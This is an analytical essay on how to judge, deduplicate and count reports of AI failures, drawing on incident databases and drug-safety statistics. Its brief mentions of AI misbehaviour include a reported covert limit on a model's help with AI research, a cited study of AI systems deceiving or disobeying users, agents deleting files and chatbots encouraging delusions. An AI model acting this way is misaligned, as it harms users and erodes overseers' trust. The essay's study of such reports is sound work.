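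A test with no failures still sets an upper limit on the failure rate. If 300 runs produce no failures, the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)^300 equals 0.05, which is just under 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives roughly the same bound. So "not reproduced" should read "0 failures in 300 runs, so the rate is probably below 1%". If a million people a day ask similar questions, a rate below 1% could still mean almost 10,000 bad answers a day.

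These calculations assume that every run has the same chance of failing and that the runs do not affect one another. These assumptions fail if the provider changes the model halfway through the test or reuses stored answers.

Rerunning a prompt is impractical for reproducing the rarest faults, though heavy public use will still produce them, as *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers plain sampling computationally infeasible for events with probabilities between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

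There are faster methods. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause the model partway through its answers, continue mainly from the beginnings that look most likely to lead to the failure, and correct statistically for that selection. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) instead trains the model's internal numerical parameters to help estimate how often the original model would fail. The first method requires reading the model's internal signals and the second requires changing its parameters, so someone using the model through a website can use neither. Requiring outsiders to reproduce a report of a very rare fault therefore means, in effect, that only the developer can confirm it.

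### Why a reproduction fails

A failed reproduction has at least five possible explanations, and only one of them reflects badly on the reporter.

| Explanation | When the behavior would reappear | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Never, except by coincidence | A complete provider log with no such exchange |
| Omitted context | After the tester restores the missing messages, files or instructions | The full conversation and whatever the model read |
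| Rarity | After enough reruns | A log of the original answer and a larger test |
| Changed model | On the old version | A timestamp, a version number and access to that version |
| Personalization | With the reporter's memory and settings | A test from the reporter's account or an exact copy of its state |

A failure to reproduce a fault is weaker evidence against the reporter when the fault would be rare. Suppose a tester initially thinks a report is equally likely to be forged or honest, and that if it is honest, the fault would appear in 1% of runs. Twenty runs without the fault reduce the probability that the report is honest only from 50% to 45%, while 300 reduce it to about 5%. If the fault would appear in 0.1% of runs, 300 runs without it still leave the probability at 43%. These figures assume that the tester used the same model and context as the reporter.

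Checking the model's name may not be enough to match the model used in a report. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had secretly limited the model's usefulness for AI research, then reversed the policy after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". A day later, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would continue to downgrade some requests, though it said the restrictions did not affect the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work. Two people can therefore select the same model on the same day and be treated differently because of what they ask. A tester who simplifies a researcher's prompt to make it easier to rerun may remove whatever triggered the restriction.

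### Screenshots, links, logs and signatures

A screenshot is the weakest of the usual records. Anyone can change the text of a web page in their own browser and then screenshot the result, and a screen recording made after the edit is no better. Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VCT*, add that users can silently edit exported text. They also note that even an unaltered record can mislead, because chatbots let people edit earlier prompts, regenerate answers and delete messages.

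Two complaints about Anthropic show how little an outsider may have to go on when a complaint first appears. A viral post on X claimed that Anthropic had banned a user and displayed a message saying it had reported the user to the authorities. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic: Viral Claude "Banned and reported to authorities" message isn't real* reports that Anthropic said the message was not real. In April 2026, Pato Molina, the chief technology officer of the Argentine financial company Belo, complained that Anthropic had shut down more than 60 of its Claude accounts without explanation. This complaint was true, and NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* says that Belo later regained access and that the suspension was a false positive. As with Tencent's apology, Anthropic's admission about Belo is stronger evidence than its denial of the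 viral message.

A shared conversation link is better evidence than a screenshot because the provider hosts it at its own web address, where a user cannot type in a different answer. But the link may not show the memory or custom instructions that shaped the answer, and Xing and colleagues point out that such links often refer to records the provider can still change. A skeptic should read the whole conversation for an earlier message that asked for the bad behavior, since the link may show a real insult from a chatbot that the user told to play a rude waiter.

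Sharing a link to a conversation can also expose the reporter. *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026) describes how shared Claude conversations appeared in Google search results in July. Some reportedly contained names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. A nearly identical problem had exposed almost 100,000 ChatGPT conversations and had also affected xAI's chatbot Grok. Anthropic correctly said that people who share a conversation make it publicly accessible, but someone who wants to show a safety team one bad medical answer may not expect to publish their symptoms.

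Provider logs can settle most disputes about whether an exchange took place. Outsiders cannot forge them without breaking into the provider's systems, and they may record the model version, settings and hidden instructions that a reporter never sees. But the provider decides how to store them and what to disclose. Xing and colleagues note that plaintiffs have submitted complete conversation records in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, two lawsuits over alleged harm from chatbots. Authenticating such records depends on measures like seizing devices, trusting that the platform's logs are unaltered, or getting the other side to admit that the records are genuine. Someone searching the logs may also read a very private conversation. A safety team can reduce the intrusion by asking for the reporter's consent and a session identifier, then opening only that session.

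Xing and colleagues propose a signed record that neither the user nor the provider could alter alone. Their system computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, for each question and answer. Each hash covers the one before it, so changing an early message would change every later hash. The system combines the hashes of all conversations in an account into one, which the user and the provider both sign. If the provider later rewrites an answer, or the user rewrites a prompt, the altered text no longer matches the signed hash. Edited prompts and regenerated answers become separate branches, and deleting a conversation leaves a trace that it once existed.

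A prototype performed its main cryptographic operations in milliseconds and added 0.9% to the storage for 21 kilobytes of text. The greater obstacle is persuading providers to sign evidence that someone might use against them. Even with signatures, users can share a fragment of a conversation, which may omit the request that provoked an answer. And if a private conversation leaks with its signatures, the user can no longer plausibly deny having written it.

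### Google's AI Overviews

In May 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, above its search results for everyone in the United States. Within days, people were posting absurd examples, including one that suggested using glue to keep cheese on a pizza and another that recommended eating rocks. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* reports that running the search reproduced the rock advice, and traces the advice to the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. The article also says that many of the most viral screenshots were fake.

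Google acknowledged that "some odd, inaccurate or unhelpful AI Overviews certainly did show up". It explained that the glue advice came from forum jokes and that a geological software company's website had republished the satire about rocks. It also said that people had shared many faked screenshots, including some with dangerous advice about leaving dogs in cars, smoking during pregnancy, and depression. Google said those overviews never appeared, but did not explain how it had established this.

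Google encouraged anyone who saw such a screenshot to run the search themselves. That would have been good advice on the first day, but Google gave it after making more than a dozen technical changes, including new limits on when overviews appeared and extra restrictions for health. Platformer could no longer get the rock advice when it published, and Fortune (2024) got no overview when it tried searches for pizza, cheese and glue. A reader who tested a real error and a forged one that week could have found no overview for either. Only tests from before the changes, or Google's own records, could distinguish them.

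The real errors also made the fakes more believable. Platformer remarked that once Google was recommending that people eat rocks, almost any screenshot seemed plausible. It is reasonable to expect more failures after seeing a real one, but that doesn't verify any particular screenshot, because a forger can wait for a real failure and then circulate much worse fakes.

Google argued that the errors were rare. It said that before the screenshots went viral, practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat, and that some people seemed to be inventing nonsensical searches to provoke mistakes. Platformer objected that some of the failed searches, such as those about the religion of American presidents, were ordinary. Google also said it had found violations of its content policies on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that showed an overview. But an answer can be wrong without violating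 a policy, and because the rate is based on unique queries, a bad answer to a popular question may count once however many people see it.

A similar mixture appeared in July 2025, when Grok called itself "MechaHitler" on X. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) linked the behavior to an update that told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Grok's official account acknowledged "inappropriate posts" and said that xAI was removing them. The next day, an X user attached a note, preserved in Birdwatch Archive (2025), to a screenshot of another supposed Grok message. The user called the screenshot fake but granted that Grok had made other "wild statements". This is one anonymous user's judgment, based mainly on the message's lack of a credible source. Removing the real posts was sensible, but it made that argument harder to check.

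In a more recent dispute about Google's AI Overviews, The Guardian ran health searches and showed the summaries to medical charities. Pancreatic Cancer UK said that one summary's advice to avoid high-fat foods was "completely incorrect" and could endanger patients. Google replied that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots", according to Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice*. The Guardian had found that the same search could produce different summaries at different times. The Guardian (2026) later reported that Google had removed some of the health summaries. The removal suggests that Google saw a problem with those summaries, though it doesn't confirm every example.

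Independent testers can avoid much of this argument by generating their own evidence. *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) describes a test in which Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, used Google Lens to search for frames from misleading videos it had already investigated. The overviews for at least ten clips failed to identify the false claims. In a wider test, Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims, before and after publishing its own fact checks, and got misinformation both times. To accept these results, readers have to trust Full Fact, but they don't have to trust an anonymous user's screenshot. Full Fact's counts show that the errors exist, but estimating a failure rate would require a sample of ordinary searches.

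### Harm in a long private conversation

The hardest cases for this view are conversations that one user had with a chatbot over weeks. The user may have told it about a divorce, an illness or a plan for suicide, and each answer influenced the user's next message. A stranger cannot repeat that relationship, and asking the user to go through it again would be cruel. A strict reproduction rule would therefore exclude some of the most serious reports.

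Such a conversation can also make a rare failure likely. Suppose each answer has a 0.5% chance of encouraging a delusion, independently of the others. Over 500 answers, the user has about a 92% chance of getting at least one such answer. A tester who reruns a single message 20 times has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the risk rises as the conversation gets longer, a test in a new window will underestimate it even more. Fortune's *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (May 2026) described a behavior that nobody, including Anthropic, seemed fully able to explain. Because the behavior appeared mid-session, a tester who sends one message in a new chat may never see it.

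Defenders of reproduction have a good partial reply. If the complete record survives, a tester can load the conversation up to the message before the harmful answer and have the same model generate the next answer 300 times, without anyone having to repeat the relationship. If 60 of the 300 answers encourage the delusion, the model has about a 20% chance of doing so at that point in that conversation. Repeating the test at earlier points could show where the risk began to rise.

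Reproducing a reported answer requires the old model, its hidden instructions and any stored memory, so testers usually need the provider's cooperation or an independent panel with access to the same systems. This method also tests only one answer at a time. A single answer may look harmless even when 500 similar answers gradually isolate a person from their family, and a tester who scores only the last answer would miss that. Simulated users could test the whole conversation, but they might not respond as the real person did.

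An authentic log can establish that a chatbot gave someone a harmful answer even if it never gives that answer again, so reproduction is the wrong test for whether something happened to a particular person. The log is enough to record an incident and to justify help for the user, though a court would still have to decide whether the answer caused the harm. Reruns matter for showing that the model has a flaw that will affect other people, and for checking whether a repair has worked. If the provider has deleted both the log and the model, no one can verify the incident or test for the flaw, and the reporter should not lose credibility for that.

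## The view that databases should record and group allegations without ruling on them

People who take the archival view want databases to collect public allegations about AI systems, note who made them, and group reports of the same event. They leave it to courts, regulators, developers and researchers to decide which allegations are true. They reason that an event nobody can reproduce may still have happened, and that if no one records it while the sources still exist, there will be no earlier report to connect with later evidence, such as a second victim's account or a court ruling.

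The AI Incident Database has detailed rules for recording and grouping allegations without ruling on them. They appear in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), whose second version came out in October 2026. Under its governing principle, editors record publicly documented allegations of harm or near harm and do not "independently adjudicate every factual claim".

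Database editors could hardly rule on allegations, because they often lack the information they would need. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, point out that editors work mostly from news stories, lawsuits and other public documents, which often omit how the system was set up or how many people it harmed. Developers know more, but even their logs can be incomplete or destroyed. Paeth and colleagues argue that people should collect AI incidents despite such uncertainty, as people in aviation and cybersecurity already do with theirs.

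### The five-question test

Recording allegations does not mean recording everything. Before creating an incident, an editor asks five questions.

1. Is there a specific event? A trend or a general criticism of a product is not enough.
2. Is an AI system identifiable? The source must establish that AI was involved, though the exact model can remain unknown.
3. Did the AI help cause the harm? The harm should be one that probably would not have happened in much the same way without it. If a company's AI project exposes employee data because of ordinary access-control mistakes, the event fails this test.
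4. Was there harm, or a credible near harm, that went further than an everyday annoyance?
5. Is there enough evidence? The editor needs at least one source for the essentials of the event and must be able to express any uncertainty without speculating.

An event counts as a near harm here only if something independent of the system prevented the harm, such as a bank employee stopping a customer from sending money to a scammer who used a cloned voice. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually doesn't qualify, because the safeguard was built into the system.

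The database can therefore classify the same wrong answer differently, such as when the pharmacy chatbot recommends an adult dose for a small child. If the child takes the dose and falls ill, the editor records an incident. If a pharmacist stops the parent at the counter, it is a near harm, which also counts as an incident. If a researcher gets the answer in a test, it is at most an "issue", the database's word for a hazard.

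McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, introduced the category of "issues" for a backlog of reports that did not qualify as incidents but seemed too important to reject. At least nine concerned Israeli security forces' use of facial recognition at checkpoints for Palestinians, and none of these documented a misidentification. Editors could have called the system's existence a harm to privacy, but that would have raised the question of whether human guards would have done the same harm without it. Filing the reports as issues let editors keep them searchable without answering that question.

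The harm test also excludes most service outages. Atherton and McGregor tell editors that thousands of outage reports may show that a failure was widespread, but do not show that it harmed anyone. An outage becomes an incident when a source documents a serious consequence, such as interrupted emergency care or a material financial loss. This rule gives the number of complaints little weight on its own, which helps when someone has organized them. But an outage that wastes 20 minutes for each of 200,000 people, or about 67,000 hours in total, may also go unrecorded.

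Offensive answers are harder to classify. Under the current guide, an offensive response is not automatically an incident, and editors should look for something more, such as psychological injury or repeated harmful interaction. The insult from Tencent's Yuanbao, which already has an incident number, seems borderline under that rule.

### Sources and wording

To establish a new incident, editors prefer a primary public document, such as a regulator's notice or a court filing. Their second choice is an independent report with clear sourcing, and their third is a specialized or local source with facts unavailable elsewhere. A firsthand social media post ranks last. Editors can use one when it is the only direct evidence and can be preserved or corroborated, but they should avoid screenshots and reposts of untraceable origin.

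This ranking puts most ordinary users at the bottom, however honest they are, partly because a later reader can look up a court filing, while Jianghan's post about Yuanbao disappeared within days. But Atherton and McGregor note that an institution can be authoritative about what it said or did and still protect itself about who was responsible, so the best records often combine official documents with journalism.

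Editors then match their wording to the evidence. If the only source for the dosing error is the parent's lawsuit, the title should say that the chatbot "allegedly" recommended the dose. If the pharmacy admits that the chatbot gave the answer but denies that the answer made the child ill, the editor can state as fact that the chatbot gave it and keep "allegedly" for the claim that it caused the illness. If a regulator finds a violation, the editor reports the finding and, where useful, names the regulator. If the case is settled without an admission, the editor still describes the wrongdoing as alleged.

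Later evidence can also weaken a record. If a supposed deepfake turns out to be genuine footage, for example, editors should revise the entry, reclassify it or remove it from the incident collection.

### Duplicates, variants and new incidents

In this database, a report is a source document and an incident is the editors' short account of an event. One incident can have many reports. A variant is a separate event that involves the same system as a recorded incident and has substantially similar causes and harms. The following invented submissions all concern one pharmacy chain's chatbot.

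| Submission | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A local newspaper says the chatbot gave a father an adult dose for his toddler, who spent a night in the hospital | New incident | A specific event with harm, not yet on record |
| A television station interviews the same father and says the stay lasted two nights | Additional report | The same event, with a disputed detail |
| Three months later, the father sues the pharmacy | Additional report | A later stage of the same event |
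| A newspaper in another state says the chatbot gave a grandmother an adult dose for a five-year-old, who fell ill | Variant | A separate event with the same system and a similar cause and harm |
| A customer tells a reporter that the chatbot showed her prescriptions to a stranger | New incident, perhaps linked to the first | A different cause and a different harm |
| An anonymous account posts a screenshot of a dosing answer and writes "this nearly killed my son", with no date or place | Editorial review | It could concern the toddler, another child or nobody |

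The six submissions describe at least three events and three harmed people, but they produce only two new incident entries, because the variant belongs with the first incident. Neither the number of submissions nor the number of incidents measures how many people the chatbot harmed.

The grandmother's case is uncertain because the pharmacy may have switched to another company's model between the two events, so the same wrong answer could have different causes. When editors cannot establish that the system and the cause match, Atherton and McGregor advise them to link the two events as related incidents instead. Editors may also create a new incident when classifying an event as a variant would hide an important difference in place or institutional response.

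Variants exist mainly to save labor. McGregor and colleagues asked what would happen if someone reported every misidentification by the checkpoint system. Giving each one its own incident would overwhelm the editors, while treating them all as duplicates would lose track of the people misidentified. Editors cannot always record variants, however, because public sources may lack the necessary detail. Paeth and colleagues describe reports that group crashes involving the same vehicle system without enough information to tell the crashes apart.

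### How automated matching works

Matching by hand becomes slow as a database grows. A collection of 5,000 reports contains about 12.5 million possible pairs, so most automated methods begin with a fast filter that picks out candidate pairs.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used such a filter to combine the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor. They first joined records that shared a database number or an article's web address. They then clustered the remaining records that were dated within 45 days of each other and had a text similarity score of at least 0.2. The score runs from 0 for no words in common to 1 for the same words in the same proportions, with rare words counting for more. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran two searches for each news article, one on its full text and one on facts extracted from it, such as the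 system, the cause and the outcome. They kept the 150 closest matches from each search. A pair that a filter wrongly discards may never get a closer look. For instance, a lawsuit filed three months after the harm could fall outside a 45-day window.

The next step is to decide which candidates match. Similar wording is an unreliable guide, because two people may describe separate file deletions by the same coding agent in nearly the same words, while a victim and a journalist may describe one event very differently. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) faced both problems in *Scheming in the wild* with posts on X about AI systems that deceived or disobeyed their users. They grouped posts with similar meanings, then merged groups that named the same product and action within 60 days and met a minimum similarity score. They also checked 14 viral incidents individually. This reduced 895 reports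 to 698 incidents, though they acknowledge that the method could miss duplicates or merge separate events.

Probabilistic record linkage does this more carefully by giving each detail a weight. The weight depends on how often two reports would agree or disagree on that detail if they described the same event, compared with how often they would if they described different events. The figures below are invented.

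| Comparison of two reports | If same event | If different events | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both name ChatGPT | 95% | 30% | 3.2 |
| Both name the same small town | 80% | 0.1% | 800 |
| Dates are within two days | 90% | 1% | 90 |
| Victims' ages differ | 10% | 98% | 0.1 |

Agreement on the town counts far more than agreement on ChatGPT, because different events rarely share a small town. If one pair in 100,000 describes the same event, multiplying the odds by the first three ratios raises the probability of a match to about 70%. The difference in ages then lowers it to about 19%. This calculation assumes that the details are independent, which is often untrue.

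### vigiMatch's record in drug safety

Drug safety agencies have used this method for years. VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects, held 44 million reports in January 2026, and a program called vigiMatch searches it for duplicates. *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026) compares a new version of vigiMatch with the previous one. Both versions compare only pairs of reports that share a drug and a broad category of side effect. The previous version adds up the logarithms of ratios like those above, while the new one weights each kind of evidence by an amount learned from labeled examples.

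Precision is the share of flagged pairs that are duplicates. Recall is the share of known duplicates that the program finds, and it varied between test sets.

| Version | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Previous, drugs | 41% | 24–53% |
| New, drugs | 54% | 40–86% |
| New, vaccines | 92% | 80–85% |

A doctor judged 100 flagged pairs for each row to measure precision. Chance could account for much of the 13-point gain for drugs in a sample that small, but recall for drugs also improved on every test set. Even so, if a database merged every drug pair the new version flagged, almost half of those merges would be wrong.

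The previous version did much worse on reports from two African countries. In one, removing the suspected duplicates would have cut the collection from 19,042 reports to 13,363. A doctor checked 15 of the flagged pairs and found no duplicates. The program used worldwide frequencies, so a drug that was rare globally but common in that country made unrelated patients look like the same person. Mass treatment campaigns, which give many similar people the same drug on the same days, added to the problem. The new version, which calculates frequencies for each country, would leave 18,756 reports, and 6 of its 15 sampled pairs were real duplicates.

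Similarly, a program trained mainly on English-language news might treat a mention of Yuanbao in an AI report as a rare and revealing detail, even though millions of people in China use it. vigiMatch's accuracy figures do not apply to AI reports, because drug reports have standard codes for medicines and symptoms, while a post about a chatbot may contain only a screenshot and a joke.

When a detail is missing from either report, vigiMatch does not count it toward a match. Panajotovikj and Mestres (2026), in *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, used a simpler rule that counted a detail missing from both reports as a match. Their method reduced the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database from 26.3 million reports to 20.3 million. Some of the 6 million removed may have been genuine reports that looked alike because they contained so little information, an error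 they call over-deduplication. They also found about 11.1 million reports that appeared in both the FDA database and VigiBase, so adding the two totals would count these reports twice.

### Human review and the cost of errors

When precision is this low, a person usually has to make the final decision. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for the AI Incident Database that ranks existing incidents by their similarity to a new report and lets an editor choose. Using the full description as well as the title raised the ranking scores by 15 to 25 percentage points.

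The bug bounty company HackerOne also leaves the decision to people. Pearson and Russchen report in *Cut the Noise, Keep the Signal* that the company's AI tool cut the median time to check a security report for duplicates from 94 seconds to 62, and that reviewers accepted 80–95% of its suggestions. These are the company's own figures and do not show how many duplicates the tool missed. Reviewers make mistakes too. Barrett and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which staff at national drug agencies, overwhelmed by false alarms, had misclassified some real duplicates.

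Allmendinger and colleagues instruct their matching program to keep records separate when a match is uncertain, because a missed match leaves a duplicate while a wrong merge erases an incident. That is a sensible default for an archive, since the erased record may be the only one of somebody's injury, and nobody will go looking for it. But missed matches also do harm by making one complaint look like several.

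Cases that get more attention also tend to have more duplicate reports. In the WHO's database, about 2.5% of the reports from 2000 to 2010 with enough information to check were duplicates, according to *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases*. The figure was 5% for fatal cases and 11% for cases from the medical literature, where several companies may read about the same case and report it separately. The most shocking AI failures probably attract the most duplicates too.

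### Why independence matters

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a chatbot has a certain fault, so the odds are 1 to 99, and that a report is three times as likely to appear if the fault exists as if it does not. One report triples the odds to 3 to 99, or a probability of about 3%. Five independent reports triple the odds five times, to 243 to 99, or a probability of about 71%.

If the five reports are copies of one screenshot, the probability that the fault exists stays at about 3%. A reader who misses the copying will think the fault probably exists when it probably does not, while wrongly merging five independent reports leads to the opposite mistake.

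Many real cases fall in between. People who have seen a viral complaint may try the same prompt, or interpret an ambiguous answer the way the first poster did. If each of the four later reports multiplies the odds by only 1.5, the resulting probability is about 13%. A journalist adds little evidence by repeating a claim, but can add a lot by rerunning the prompt or getting the developer to confirm the exchange.

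Copies are easy to mistake for independent accounts. Russo and colleagues cite two articles as an example of independent accounts of one event, in which a robot punctured a can of bear repellent at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey. But the second article attributes its facts to "local news reports", so it may rest on the same reporting as the first.

The two articles also show how merging reports can miscount victims. One headline says that 54 workers received treatment, and the other says that 24 went to the hospital. Adding the numbers would give 78 victims, which neither article supports. Keeping only the 24 would leave out people who received treatment but did not go to the hospital. The merged record should keep both figures and label what each one measures.

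A database needs to record both the number of independent sources and the number of people harmed. A single court filing may describe harm to 5,000 people, and thousands of reposts may all concern the same person. Editors can preserve both numbers by linking related reports and keeping the originals, rather than deleting those that look redundant.

### The OECD's monitor and AIAAIC

Editors choose the entries in the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, while the OECD's monitor clusters news reports about incidents and hazards. This makes a large difference to the totals. After merging duplicates, Allmendinger and colleagues counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, with 2,872 from the two edited databases and 6,129 from the OECD's monitor. To make the entries comparable, they first removed the monitor's events in which no harm had occurred or AI had played no part.

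The OECD's larger count therefore doesn't show that it has found more AI harm by the same standard. The databases also date their entries differently. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC use the date of the event where they can, while the OECD's monitor uses the news report's publication date. If newspapers first report a harm from five years ago this month, the monitor will date it to this month.

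Databases also differ in how they separate incidents. The OECD lists Yuanbao's two insults separately, but an editor at the AI Incident Database could file the second as a variant of the first if the causes seemed similar enough.

### The objection that the press decides what exists

All three databases draw on news stories, so they usually miss harms that no journalist notices. Allmendinger and colleagues say this reliance on news overrepresents large, English-speaking companies. Shaffer Shane and colleagues add that news coverage favors novel or emotional stories and deaths over technical failures, and that an incident can take days, weeks or months to reach a database.

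The AI Incident Database's editors largely agree. Atherton and McGregor say the database probably overrepresents wealthy countries, prominent companies and spectacular events. They expect it to underrepresent harm to marginalized groups and harm inside private organizations or through ordinary administration. They ask editors to search local outlets, regulators' notices and sources in other languages, and they warn researchers not to treat a lack of records for a country or industry as evidence that it has no incidents.

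This is honest, but it does not recover the missing cases. Zhang and colleagues widened the search to hundreds of millions of articles, many of them in Chinese, but kept an article for matching only if it identified the main party involved, the type of incident, the AI system, and a time or place. Many complaints from ordinary users would fail that test even if a newspaper mentioned them. Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected users' posts directly instead of relying on journalists, but this favors people who use X and take screenshots. They also used a language model to screen out fakes, and admit that some may have got through.

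Companies disclose few AI incidents themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and the companies reported only 33 of them in their filings. Without the press, the public record of AI failures would be much smaller, though the press also determines much of what it contains.

### The objection that readers treat allegations as findings

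Critics can also point out that an official-looking number and title make an accusation seem more certain than it is. McGregor and colleagues explained in a blog post about the 2022 definitions that something usually counts as an incident if someone alleges that it meets the criteria. A company can therefore get an entry because of a claim that later proves false.

The editors reply that an incident title summarizes what sources support and is not a finding of legal liability or technical cause. They ask researchers to read the underlying reports and not to compare companies' safety by incident counts without knowing how much people use each product. A company may have many entries because it sells many products or because editors have gone back and tagged old incidents more thoroughly.

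Even careful researchers can drop these warnings when they use the data. The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an *alleged* harm or near harm. Allmendinger and colleagues draw on it for their 9,001 incidents, but describe them as ones "in which AI systems directly or indirectly caused harm". Their coding instructions treat a harm alleged in a lawsuit or complaint as a reported harm, so an unproved accusation can count the same as a confirmed injury in the total.

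Cautious wording in a title is easy to lose when someone turns the title into a row of data. A separate field marking each claim as alleged, admitted or officially found would be harder to overlook. One classification scheme used with the AI Incident Database already does something similar for technical causes. According to Paeth and colleagues, its annotators mark each cause as "known" or "potential" and save the passage they relied on, so that someone with better evidence can change the label. In 2024, the scheme covered 188 of the database's more than 750 incidents.

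## The view that reports should be counted and compared, as in drug safety

In March 2025, a woman in Utah told the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that her son was having a delusional breakdown and that ChatGPT was advising him not to take his prescribed medication. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* published the complaint but could not verify it, because the FTC had removed the details that would identify her.

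A drug-safety statistician would ask whether encouraged delusions make up a larger share of complaints about ChatGPT than of complaints about other chatbots, rather than try to settle whether her account is true. If they do, someone should find out why, even if nobody can prove any single complaint. On this view, reports are mainly useful for deciding what to investigate next.

### How drug-safety reporting works

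Trials of a new drug often leave out pregnant women, children and elderly people, and are usually too small to detect rare side effects. So after approval, regulators also collect spontaneous reports, in which a doctor, patient or manufacturer describes a suspected side effect. In the United States these go to the FDA, which codes the reactions using a standard medical dictionary so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are counted together. The FDA is now combining its separate reporting systems into one, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which will also take consumer complaints and whistleblower submissions.

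A person can report a reaction if they only suspect that a drug caused it. The illness itself, another drug or coincidence may have been the cause. The FDA warns that nobody has medically confirmed the reports and that they cannot show how often a reaction occurs. In a 2014 notice, which the economics research organization NBER keeps with its copy of the data, the FDA also wrote, "Comparisons between drugs cannot be made from these data."

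This rules out comparing the drugs' risks, but not the makeup of their reports. *Detecting adverse high-order drug combinations from individual case safety reports* (2025) explains that the databases cannot give true rates because they do not contain the number of people who took each drug. Statisticians instead use disproportionality analysis, which tests whether a side effect makes up a larger share of a drug's reports than expected. If it does, they call the pattern a signal, meaning a reason to investigate.

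### The two ratios

Suppose a database holds 1,000 reports about model A and 10,000 about other models. Thirty of the reports about model A describe it encouraging delusions, and 60 of the reports about other models describe the same behavior.

| | Encouraged delusions | Everything else | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| Other models | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides a complaint's share of the reports about one model by its share of the reports about other models. Delusions make up 3% of the reports about model A and 0.6% of the reports about other models, so the PRR is 5. The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares, which gives (30 ÷ 970) ÷ (60 ÷ 9,940), or about 5.1. The two ratios are close whenever the complaint is a small part of all reports.

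Anyone comparing published PRRs should check how each was calculated, because papers define the PRR differently. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (2026) uses, for drugs, the equivalent of model A's share of the delusion reports divided by its share of all other reports. That definition would give 3.75 here. The ROR is the same whether the comparison is between models or between types of report.

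Chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap this large. If the model made no difference, about 8 of model A's 1,000 reports would concern delusions, not 30, and the 95% confidence interval for the PRR runs from 3.2 to 7.7. The ratio is much less reliable when counts are small, as *Advances in Ontology-Based Mining of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2025) warns. If statisticians expect 0.01 reports, one person's report makes the observed count 100 times the expected count. Statisticians often add 0.5 to both counts, which reduces the ratio from 100 to about 3.

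Searching many combinations also produces false signals. A database with 50 models and 200 types of complaint has 10,000 pairs to test. Even if no model differed from the rest, about 250 pairs would have a 95% interval entirely above 1.

### What a ratio of 5 supports

A PRR of 5 is a good reason to look into model A. An investigator could read the 30 reports, remove duplicates, check whether the complaints have anything in common, and test the model. But the investigator couldn't conclude from the PRR that model A is five times as likely to encourage a delusion, because the table doesn't include the number of users.

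If model A has 10 million users and the other models have 100 million, model A has 3 delusion reports per million users and the others have 0.6, again a ratio of 5. If model A also has 100 million users, it has only 0.3 per million, half the rate of the others. In that case, its PRR is high because its users complain much less about everything else.

Changes in unrelated complaints can also move the ratio. Suppose 500 of the reports about model A concern billing, and the company fixes its billing system before the next year. Another 30 delusion reports that year would make up 6% of 500, and the PRR would double to 10 with no change in risk. A rush of complaints about a price increase would lower the PRR and could hide a real problem.

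The ratio also depends on the choice of comparison models. People who are lonely or distressed may prefer companion chatbots, just as people who are already ill take more medicine. Suppose model A is a companion chatbot, and 1,500 of the 10,000 other reports also concern companion chatbots, including 45 of the 60 about delusions. Delusions then account for 3% of the reports about those other companion chatbots, the same share as for model A, so the ratio is 1. Model A may still be harming people, but the reports would not be evidence that it is worse than its direct competitors.

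*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed chatbot users and found that they complained most often about lost context with ChatGPT and about sycophancy with Claude. The paper suggests that ChatGPT's result may reflect heavier use for long conversations. The comparison rests on only 170 written answers, and the researchers did not check whether different coders would have classified them the same way.

### Under-reporting and publicity

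The share of incidents that get reported varies widely between fields. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies found that a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. By contrast, Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft are reported. The share can also be very uncertain. According to Novak (2026), in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans*, Americans aged 60 and over reported losing $3 billion to fraud in 2025, while the FTC estimated the true loss at between $13.5 billion and $119.5 billion. Reports therefore accounted for between 2.5% and 22% of the money lost.

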